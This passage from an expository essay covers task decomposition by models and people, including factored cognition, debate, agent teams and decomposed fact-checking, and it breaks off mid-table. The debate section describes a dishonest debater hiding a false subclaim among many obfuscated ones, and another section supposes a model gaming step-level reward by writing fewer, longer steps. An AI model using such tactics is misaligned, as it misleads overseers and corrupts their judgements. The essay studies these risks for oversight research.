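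The training has two stages. Cui and colleagues first discarded questions that the untrained orchestrator could already solve, and had stronger models attempt the rest. The orchestrator then learned to imitate 61,201 examples from the stronger models. In 15.6% of these, the model answered without dividing the question. In 49.5%, it wrote one plan whose subtasks could all run at once, and in 30.4% it assigned one subtask at a time. In the remaining 4.4%, it repaired a plan that had failed. Cui and colleagues say the orchestrator could already solve the questions in the undivided examples, which seems to contradict their statement that they discarded such questions.

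In the second stage, the orchestrator practised on 2,976 questions that the stronger models had failed to solve. It made eight attempts at each, and every attempt received a reward of

R = b(1 − 0.1c) + (1 − b)S

where b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost of the worker calls on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is a small credit of at most 0.1 for a well-formed plan. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.9 and 1, and a wrong one earns no more than 0.1. Training compares the attempts turn by turn and makes the more successful choices more likely.

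The reward determines when dividing is worthwhile. A direct answer calls no workers, so c is 0 and the answer earns 1 if correct. With a plan whose c is 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.92. Ignoring S, an orchestrator that answers directly with 80% accuracy should write that plan only if it would raise accuracy above about 87%. On questions the orchestrator would get wrong with or without a plan, S could still encourage planning, because only a plan can earn S.

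The cost term measures money, not the number of parts, so a plan with many cheap calls can score higher than one with a single expensive call. In one training example, a multiple-choice question asks which of four statements about statistics are true. The plan follows the question's wording and divides the task into five subtasks, four that each send one statement to a cheap model and a fifth that asks Claude Opus 4.6 to combine the verdicts.

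Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks rose from 48.1% before training to 61.3% after imitation and 77.0% after the second stage. The cost per question fell from about 18 cents to 10. But the orchestrator was also learning which worker to use, and Cui and colleagues don't report how many subtasks it made before and after training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing tasks better.

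*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* separates the two decisions. Its planner, also a small model, first divides the task without information about which workers are available. It then chooses how to handle each subtask, for example with one worker or with several that debate the answer. During training, the planner writes eight divisions of each task and tries eight ways of carrying out each one. A division's reward is the average result of its eight tries, compared with the averages for the other divisions. A good division therefore gets credit even if some ways of carrying it out fail. The cost of worker calls counts only in the second decision, because the researchers expected the best number of parts to vary from task to task.

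Training raised the planner's average score on eight benchmarks from 38.3 to 51.5. A larger model without this training scored 36.6, so a generally more capable planner was no substitute. When the researchers kept the trained planner's divisions but gave every subtask to a single worker, the score was still 50.4, with an average of 1.68 worker calls per task. Each subtask needs at least one call, so the trained planner, which could create up to eight subtasks per task, averaged at most about 1.7. A divided task has at least two subtasks, so the planner must have left at least three in ten tasks whole. There is no matching figure for the untrained planner, and part of the improvement may come from better-worded subtasks.

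Another approach, hierarchical preference learning, trains an agent on pieces of work of several sizes (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*). The method uses pairs of better and worse behaviour to make the agent more likely to choose the better one. Some pairs compare whole attempts at a task, some compare attempts from a single step onwards, and others compare short groups of actions, such as going to a fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. Training starts with short groups where one choice is clearly better, then adds longer groups and closer comparisons.

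Gao and colleagues tried four ways of forming the groups. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, dividing each attempt into three equal groups gave an average score of 65.2, and using groups of three actions gave 66.3. Starting a new group wherever the agent was unusually uncertain gave 66.9, and having GPT-4o group the actions by meaning gave 67.3. The last two scores are too close to show which method is better. With a smaller agent, grouping by meaning was still best, but three equal groups came second. All four did better than training only on whole attempts or single steps. Unlike the two orchestrators, the agent learns to act well within a division it is given, not to make the division itself.

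### How far "fixed" is the right word

Instructions can greatly change how many parts a model divides a task into. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues relaxed their filter and had the language model split the kitchen tasks more and more finely, up to an average of 52 checkpoints per task. The robot succeeded 40.2% of the time with no rewarded checkpoints, 50.4% with an average of 5, and 37.6% with an average of 52. Part of the decline occurred because more checkpoints meant more total reward for partial progress. With 14 checkpoints per task, capping that total raised success from 44.1% to 47.7%.

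These preferences are therefore usually better described as defaults than as fixed. A model tends to return to a certain structure when the request doesn't specify one, but a prompt, a different planning procedure or further training can change this. Some defaults are harder to change than others. Qwen3-Max, for example, hardly deepened its category trees even when told to.

Changing the default number of parts doesn't make the model adapt that number to each task. A developer who asks for five parts instead of ten may get five for every task. Similarly, a planner that learns in training to make fewer parts on average could do well if most of its tasks are small, but divide a large task too coarsely. The published results for these trained planners don't include part counts by task size, so they can't rule this out.

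## Factored cognition when a model chooses the parts

If a planner leaves something out of an ordinary task, someone usually notices when the result doesn't work. Factored cognition lacks that safeguard because it is meant for questions that are too hard for anyone to check directly. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains that the method instead makes the steps of the reasoning explicit so that people can supervise them. Ought, a research organisation, ran some of the first experiments with the method.

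### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model on such divisions. An expert works with several copies of the model to answer a question, such as which of three halls a conference should book. The expert asks a subquestion, such as how many people each hall holds, and a copy of the model answers it without seeing the other subquestions. The expert reads the answer, asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of them combines the answers into a choice of hall. The model then trains on the original question and the combined answer, so that it learns to give such answers directly.

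At first the model answers at random and can't help the expert, so it learns only what the expert could answer alone. The expert and several copies of the model can then answer slightly harder questions together, and the model learns from those answers. Repeating the cycle should produce a model that answers roughly as a huge team of experts would, although the expert only splits one question at a time and combines a few answers. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert writes subquestions and combines answers, and it generates the training examples.

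The method assumes that every hard question can be divided into easier parts, and that the overseer can judge each part and how the answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues state a weaker condition, that several copies of the model working with an expert must do better than one copy alone. If the model chooses the parts, a suitable division must exist and the model must also be able to find it.

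Their experiments tested the training method, not these assumptions. They used five small computational problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written algorithm replaced the expert. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of example divisions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks or whether a model could learn to do so.

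### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review then rated single steps, such as how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotations. A claim passed only if every step passed.

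The study covered 49 claims, with an average of 4.2 steps per claim and 7.5 judgements per step. At the best settings, the method classified 34 claims correctly (69%). It accepted one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. However, Ought picked those settings after seeing the results, and judges who saw no evidence scored 55% when their settings were picked the same way. Under a simpler rule, where a step passed if about three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. It classified 28 claims correctly, compared with 25 for rejecting every claim.

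For eight of the nine false claims that passed, the judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the review discussed the politics and that the reviewer was excited about the film spreading. None of them connected the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which cannot show that something is absent.

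Larger trees would also need much more reliable judges, because a true claim fails if judges wrongly reject even one step. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would settle more claims than trees of depth 2. With as many subclaims per node as in the study, a depth-5 tree would have about 150 steps. For half of the true claims to pass, judges could wrongly reject only about one valid step in 220. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the share of true claims that failed in the study implies that judges wrongly rejected roughly one valid step in seven.

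### Relays and arithmetic

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which the workers chose the parts themselves. A programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes on each.

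Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with people working alone. Most volunteers worked on only a few problems, and more practice might have improved the results. One volunteer recalled sometimes opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step. Progress was easiest when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, but finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

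EleutherAI, a group that studies language models, tested factored cognition on GPT-3. The simplest task was evaluating nested arithmetic expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. When the examples showed every intermediate step, accuracy rose from 15% to 66% on the shallowest expressions and from 1.6% to 17% on the deepest. The brackets determined the steps, so GPT-3 only had to follow them.

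A harder task defined a chain of functions, each in terms of two values of the one before it. GPT-3 listed the values it needed, separate calls computed them, and another call combined them. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 22% at the first level, but only from 0% to 0.9% at the third. The sample prompt for the listing step contains mistakes that may have lowered accuracy if the experiment used it. By the prompt's own definitions, g(5) depends on f(6) and f(2), but the solved example lists f(3) and f(7).

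Dividing the work made almost no difference on MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% with or without worked solutions, while guessing would score 20%. The model had to decide which calculations each problem required, and the worked solutions often left those decisions implicit.

### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in summarising novels. A program cut each book into passages short enough for a GPT-3 model to read. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the joined summaries of about 10 to 13 passages at a time, and continued until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better summary from pairs. They checked each summary only against the text the model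 had been given, so they could supervise it without reading whole books.

Wu and colleagues then had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the whole-book summaries out of 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than the model's work on any individual step, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next.

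Some of the mistakes came from where the text was cut. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and some earlier summaries. Moving the cuts at random noticeably changed the final summaries.

Wu and colleagues also describe a loss that would not be visible in any single summary. Growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details across twenty chapters, each too minor for a chapter summary. The book's summary then omits the resentment, even though every chapter summary is reasonable.

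### Who chose the parts

| Experiment | Who chose the parts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification on five computational problems | A hand-written algorithm, which a model learned to imitate | Learned almost as fast as from correct answers |
| Film reviews | Experts who had read the whole review | 69% correct at the best settings |
| Relay | The players, as they worked | 4 of 40 problems solved |
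| Nested arithmetic | The brackets in the expression | 17% to 66% correct, against 2% to 15% without steps |
| Word problems | GPT-3, guided by worked solutions | About the same as guessing |
| Book summaries | A fixed program | A few summaries close to human quality |

The clear successes all relied on divisions that people or the task itself had fixed. Results were poor when the workers had to find the parts themselves, in the relay and the word problems. But these tasks also had the least obvious structure, and GPT-3 might have failed them even with a perfect division. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same model the same problems twice, once with an expert's division and once with its own.

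Trained orchestrators such as the one by Cui and colleagues choose their own subtasks, and their accuracy improved substantially with training. That training needed questions with known answers, which factored cognition is supposed to work without. When nobody can check the answer, an orchestrator would have to divide the question using habits it learned elsewhere.

### Omissions that accumulate with depth

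Suppose each division covers a share q of what matters in the question or task above it, and nobody notices what was left out. After d levels, the leaves (the parts that aren't divided further) cover q^d of what matters in the original. With q = 0.9 and d = 4, that is about 66%, so about a third is missing even if every leaf is done perfectly.

A value of 0.9 is plausible for short tasks. In the web plans that Aghzal and colleagues collected, models left out 2% to 12% of the human steps, although some of those steps may have been optional. The models' lists were much less complete on the long grid missions that Malek and colleagues used.

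A shallow tree has fewer levels at which something can be lost, but its leaves are larger, so they are harder to answer or judge. The table gives an invented example with 625 hours of work, where each division makes five equal parts and the chance of handling a leaf of s hours correctly is exp(−s/20). The last two columns show the coverage, q^d, multiplied by this chance.

| Depth | Hours per leaf | Leaves handled correctly | Share of the task done, q = 0.9 | Share of the task done, q = 0.8 |
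|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 29% | 23% | 18% |
| 3 | 5 | 78% | 57% | **40%** |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | **62%** | 39% |

A decomposer that always stopped after two levels, as the models in *LawFlow* did, would leave out only 19% of this task at q = 0.9, but it would complete less than a quarter of the work because most of its leaves would be too large. Dividing further helps until the added omissions outweigh the gain from smaller leaves, which happens sooner when each division is less complete. A developer who gets a model to divide further without making each division more complete will therefore get only part of the possible benefit.

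The calculation also shows that checking the root division helps most. In a tree of depth 4 with five branches per node, the root is one of 156 divisions. If a person makes sure that the root division leaves nothing out, coverage rises from 66% to 73%. Doing the same for one of the 125 divisions at the lowest level adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

This calculation doesn't account for losses like the twenty small details in the novel. Every passage of the book appears in some leaf, so coverage is complete and q equals 1, yet the theme disappears because the division separates details that matter only in combination. A model that uses a standard outline for every conference or report is likely to make such cuts, because it doesn't choose where to cut by looking for weak connections in the task, and asking it for more parts would lead to more of these cuts.

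### One model at every node

People who divide a task differently tend to leave out different things, so comparing their divisions can reveal gaps. In factored cognition with language models, the same model may make every division in the tree. The q^d calculation is based on omissions being spread evenly over everything that matters. But if the model tends to overlook a subject, such as access for disabled visitors, it may leave that subject out of the plans for the hall, travel and registration. Total coverage might then stay well above 66%, but coverage of access would be zero. This can be worse for an overseer than a larger random loss, because no other part of the tree would reveal the gap.

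Taking a vote among several samples from the same model repairs only the omissions that vary between samples. Suppose the model misses 10% of what matters at each division, and the plan keeps whatever at least two of three samples list. The vote reduces the misses at each division to about 3% if the samples' omissions are independent, but leaves them at 10% if every sample omits the same things.

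| What the model misses | Coverage of each division after voting | Coverage at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A different 10% on each run | 97% | 89% |
| The same 8% on every run, and about 2% at random | 92% | 71% |
| The same 10% on every run | 90% | 66% |

Voting therefore worked for the Towers of Hanoi, where errors were mostly random, but not for the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping.

It is not known how often copies of one model omit the same things. The film review study gives an indirect reason for concern, because at least four people judged every step and most of them still failed to notice that the same evidence was missing. Copies of one model presumably differ less than people do. Using different models may help less than hoped, since in *TaxoBench* the newer models' trees agreed with one another about twice as much as two people's trees did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in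 emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the more general worry that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad outcomes for a group.

Iterated amplification makes a shared blind spot harder to find. The model learns from the combined answers, so its training examples also lack whatever the subquestions left out. In the next round, copies of the trained model answer the subquestions, which in effect adds a level to the tree. Nobody writes out the full tree, and the trained model may reach its answers in a completely different way, so an overseer can't inspect the divisions afterwards to see what they missed.

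### Revising the tree

A defender of factored cognition can reply that the first division doesn't have to be final. In the procedure Christiano and colleagues propose, the expert reads each answer before asking the next subquestion. If the answer about the halls mentions that one has no lift, the expert can then ask about access.

If the decomposer notices and repairs a share r of its omissions at each node, coverage per level rises from q to q + r(1 − q). With q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, each division covers 95%, and a tree of depth 4 covers 81% instead of 66%. To cover 90% at that depth, the decomposer would have to repair about three-quarters of its omissions at every node.

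Revising a plan is most likely to work when an answer contradicts the plan or mentions something unexpected. A missing subquestion has no answer, so it can't prompt a revision in either way. If nobody asks about access and none of the other answers mentions lifts, the decomposer has no new reason to think of access.

The experiments with people suggest that r can be low. The judges in the film study who rated a whole claim could see all its subclaims together but still overlooked what was missing. In the longest relay, each player could change anything in the code, but a one-line bug survived until the 41st and last player. Goldhaber and Evans think the code was too complex for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes. Small contexts make each step easier, but they leave workers with too little information to question the plan.

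Models may revise even less than people. In *LawFlow*, models returned to earlier steps far less often than law students did, although the prompts encouraged the models to continue in order. In one condition of the study by Oota and colleagues, models could revise their plans, but nobody checked whether the revisions restored anything missing.

To estimate r directly, researchers could take complete expert divisions, delete one necessary subquestion from each, give a model the remaining questions with their answers, and measure the share of deleted subquestions it restores. They should repeat the test with gaps the model left in its own divisions, since it may easily restore a part that an experimenter removed at random but not one it never thinks of. Asking a different model to look for these gaps would show how much of the problem comes from using one model throughout.

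### When a debater chooses the division

The decomposers considered so far make mistakes but aren't trying to mislead anyone. In debate, another proposal for supervising work that people can't judge directly, a bad division may help a model win. Two models try to win by arguing opposite sides of a question, and they divide the question as they argue. For example, one submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes one step of the trace, and they continue until the judge only has to check which version of a software library the program uses.

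This lets a dishonest debater create what Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The debater splits an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't tell which one is false, even if both debaters know that one of them must be. If there are 1,000 subclaims and the opponent has to challenge one, a random guess will miss the false one 99.9% of the time. Earlier debate experiments produced this problem unintentionally. One way to avoid it is to require the complete argument in writing, but then the debaters can no longer save effort by examining only the disputed part.

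Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the divisions but change the opponent's role. A prover divides the claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. A dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding the false subclaim so well that even the prover can't find it, because the estimator can assign low probabilities to the subclaims and the prover can't reliably show that any of these estimates is unreasonable.

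Their theorem guarantees that an honest prover who has a suitable division can always win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does. A suitable division consists of subproblems that the prover can solve and is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the original claim. The prover needs to find only one such division, but if all the divisions it can find efficiently are unstable, the protocol rejects even a correct argument. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability.

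Stability depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a claim is true only if ten independent subclaims are all true. If the estimator gives each a probability of 0.99, the claim has a probability of 0.90. Lowering each estimate to 0.94 reduces this to 0.54, so the division is unstable. If the claim is true when at least six of the ten are, as when several tests provide evidence that a program works, the same change leaves its probability above 0.99.

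A model that habitually writes long lists of individually necessary steps would therefore lose many of these debates even when it was right. Adding steps generally makes such a list more fragile, so a preference for small parts could be a disadvantage here even if it makes each part easier to check. Training by debate should push the model towards stable divisions, since those win, but only if it sometimes produces them.

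The theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which neither debater can do much better by changing strategy, with the estimator adapting to the prover. The main results cover questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check step by step with the help of human judgements. The procedure for checking a proof corresponds to a plan or set of instructions, and the theorem assumes that following it would settle the question. If the plan left out a consideration, as the subclaims about the Chinese ban did, the protocol could work as designed and still approve a false conclusion.

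Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used the probabilities of subclaims given other subclaims, and the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The result is purely theoretical, so it is not yet known how often models can find stable divisions of real questions.

### Agent teams

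Teams of agents already divide large projects among themselves, although they usually see more of the project than factored cognition would allow. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, and have more trouble working as equals without a clear hierarchy. In another project, Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. The engineer in charge wrote tests to keep the agents on track without human oversight.

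Larger teams have worked on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete version, which took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and a shared graph recorded which were still unproved. Before the agents had this graph, they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

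According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who was working on a different proof of the theorem, the agents followed an account of the argument that Darmon, Diamond and Taylor published in 1995. That account already laid out the main stages, and the agents filled in the steps within each stage.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second run with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing the work. The lead agent was instructed to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

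This is a much stronger demonstration of agents dividing their own work than any of the early experiments. But the team started with a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. It also had a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas proved in the earlier run. The lead therefore didn't have to work out the top-level division, where an omission does the most damage. The team had almost 17 agents per statement, so it still had to divide the work further, and a model made those divisions.

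Poor decomposition is also unusually easy to detect in proofs. If a plan omits a necessary lemma, the proof checker rejects the result, so the agents know that something is missing. A report on a company's safety practices can look finished even when the plan for it omitted a topic.

The agents in the second run claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. A researcher could use such records to reconstruct how the lead divided each statement and how the helpers divided their shares. Repeating the run with only the final theorem, then with 10 milestones and then with all 60, would show whether the lead can supply the upper levels itself and whether the number of parts it makes depends on how much work is left to divide.

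## Checking a model's work part by part

Reports and summaries have no equivalent of a proof checker. The overseer (the person or trusted system that judges whether the work is acceptable) often has to divide the work into parts and pass them to a verifier (a person or model that checks one part at a time). How the overseer divides the work can change the verdict even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

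### How trivial claims raise a score

Automated fact-checking usually has four stages. A language model splits a text into short claims, a search collects evidence for each claim, a verifier decides whether the evidence supports it, and a formula combines the verdicts. In FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, the result is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Suppose a report on a conference states that the main hall seats 900 people, when it seats 300. Checked as a single claim, this sentence scores 0%. Splitting it further might produce four claims: the conference has a main hall, the hall is a room, the hall has seats, and the hall seats 900 people. Three of the four are true, so the false sentence scores 75%.

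If a share f of the sentences in a report are false, and each sentence splits into k claims of which at most one is false, the report scores 1 − f/k. A report with half its sentences false scores 50% unsplit and 87.5% when each sentence is split into four claims. The split report would then beat an unsplit report with only a fifth of its sentences false, which scores 80%. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that trivial claims can easily inflate scores in this way.

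A stricter rule, like the one Ought used for film reviews, accepts a sentence only if every claim in it passes. Under this rule, trivial claims can't help a false sentence pass, but they make a true one more likely to fail. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a true sentence passes 95% of the time when checked whole, 81% when split into four claims and 66% when split into eight. The strict rule therefore penalises small claims, which averaging favours.

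In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) use the harmonic mean as a compromise. It is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If the verifier gives the three trivial claims 0.95 each and the false one 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the harmonic mean is 0.17. With a pass mark of 0.5, the sentence would need 20 trivial claims to pass despite the false one.

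### Whether splitting helps

Hu and colleagues had a model split texts in three different ways and compared each with leaving the texts whole. They used 382 short claims from Wikipedia and 184 longer answers by ChatGPT. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing gives 50%. VeriScore produced the fewest claims, with an average of 2.6 per short text and 5.1 per answer, compared with 3.9 and 8.7 for FActScore.

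| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, the finest division worked best with AlignScore, a weak verifier, and worst with MiniCheck, a much stronger one. With so few texts, gains of two points could easily be due to chance, but the drops of seven to nine points with FActScore are harder to attribute to chance.

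Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A verifier is more accurate on a short claim than on a long text, but each extra claim adds noise from the splitting and from the search for evidence. As an invented example, suppose noise spoils 5% of otherwise correct verdicts on whole texts and 15% on split ones. If splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy before noise from 60% to 80%, its final accuracy rises from 57% to 68%. If splitting raises a strong verifier's accuracy before noise only from 85% to 90%, its final accuracy falls from 81% to 77%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two sources of noise separately.

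*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the stronger verifier, reports a similar pattern. Splitting claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller verifiers. It also made checking two to four times as expensive, and the paper advises against splitting claims until doing so brings a clear benefit.

One text in the study by Hu and colleagues ends by saying that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on its performance in combat and on the needs of the military. FActScore turned part of this sentence into the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what the factor affects. VeriScore, which keeps only claims that seem checkable, dropped the sentence. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify such errors, FActScore more often split too finely and VeriScore more often left something out.

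According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim into smaller ones improved results only when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. When the verifier received the same evidence for every smaller claim, splitting did not improve results on two of the datasets and could reduce accuracy.

Dividing too little causes the opposite error. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a model failed to split a statement with several parts, then accepted the whole statement on evidence for only some of them.

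### The best number and size of claims

To find the best number of claims, Hu and colleagues joined one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers into a text and told GPT-4o to split it into a specified number of claims. The table shows some of the F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Sentences in the text | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
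| Not split | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 claims | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 9 claims | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Best score | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Number of claims at the best score | 1 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 6 |

F1 scores can be safely compared only within a column. A text counted as unsupported if any sentence in it was false, so longer texts were unsupported more often, and that alone affects F1.

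For texts of up to four sentences, the best number of claims equalled the number of sentences. For longer texts, the best number no longer rose steadily. Always making three claims would have lost at most 0.03 on texts of up to eight sentences, and 0.06 on texts of nine. A fixed count therefore does little harm over this range, but the range is narrow compared with the difference in length between a short answer and a long report.

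Lu and colleagues varied the size of each claim instead. They repeatedly merged human-written single facts in pairs to make claims of 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. They also split single facts into smaller pieces, some of them trivial, such as "String exists" from a fact about a poetry collection called *The String*. They measured each verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, confidence peaked at one fact per claim for Llama 3 8B, at two for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and at four for a version of T5 trained for the task. A division that suits one verifier may therefore be too fine or too coarse for another.

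Models also tend to divide text slightly more finely than people do. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. ChatGPT split 48 of the other sentences into more claims than the annotators did, and 18 into fewer. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, so current models may not show this tendency.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small network to decide when to split a claim, rewarding it when the verifier became more confident. For claims of two and four facts, average confidence was 0.07 higher than with four existing methods. Average accuracy was 0.12 higher on claims written by Perplexity, an AI search service. On claims written by ChatGPT, Lu and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as negligible, but their published figures show accuracy about 0.11 lower than the average of the other methods. For four-fact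 claims it was about 0.20 lower, even though the verifier was more confident.

On four-fact claims, several of the older methods have an accuracy of exactly 0.835 for ChatGPT and 0.392 for Perplexity. A verifier that rejected every claim would get the same scores, because 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the Perplexity claims were false. The trained network may have led the verifier to accept more claims, which would raise accuracy on the mostly true Perplexity claims and lower it on the mostly false ChatGPT claims. Confidence is therefore a risky guide to claim size, despite its correlation of 0.88 with accuracy across the conditions that Lu and colleagues plotted.

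### Grading reasoning step by step

In the best-known case, from mathematical reasoning, checking the parts worked better than checking the result. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. They trained one reward model on these judgements and another on whether final answers were correct. Each then had to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. The two had different training data, but grading by step also did better in smaller experiments that controlled for this.

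Step size affects this method too. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a 40-step solution scores 0.45. The steps were the lines the model had written, so the model being checked determined how its solution was divided. If developers trained a model to maximise this score, it could learn to write fewer and longer steps, as long as each still looked correct.

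### Checklists that experts correct

Open-ended work has no final answer to compare with, so evaluators often use checklists. In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) graded reports on 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling. A language model divided each problem into subtasks and wrote criteria for seven stages of work, from identifying the problem to analysing the results. Experts checked and corrected both the subtasks and the criteria.

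Automatic scores based on these checklists had an agreement of 0.673 with scores given by medal-winning students, where 1 is perfect. Scores based on a general rubric, the same for every problem, had an agreement of 0.012. This gap probably overstates the benefit of the checklists, because the students graded with the same checklist items as the automatic system. The measure also requires scores to match in value as well as in order. Most reports scored between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10 under the general rubric, while some stages scored only 2 or 3 under the checklists.

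The comparison cannot show whether the checklists were complete. If the model and the experts overlooked the same requirement, neither set of scores would reflect it, and agreement would stay high. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the experts' corrections from the value of having a checklist written for each problem.

In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) had experts design or validate the checklists for 11 professional tasks, such as writing clinical notes. The checklists average between 5 and 41 items, depending on the task. The one for summarising legal cases took more than ten hours of expert work, and the researchers judged that the models of the time could not write checklists of this quality.

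The researchers compared each item in a model's output with the same item in an expert's version. A missing item lowered the score, while content that matched no item on the list did not affect it. The models' outputs contained something for more than 67% of the required items, but the best model's F1 was only 26.8%. An overseer who only checked whether each topic appeared would have thought this work was much better.

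### What a shortened list hides

A ready-made list also changes how people judge the things it leaves out. The classic evidence comes from *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches and smaller branches. The researchers gave students a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures would fall under each main branch.

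The full tree had six named branches and one for "all other problems". A pruned version left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. People with the full tree had assigned 39% of failures to those three branches. The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average estimates. The last two columns show what the pruned-tree group would have answered if they had either allowed fully for the missing branches or forgotten them and scaled up the rest in proportion.

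| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Pruned tree (29 people) | If they had allowed for the gap | If they had forgotten it |
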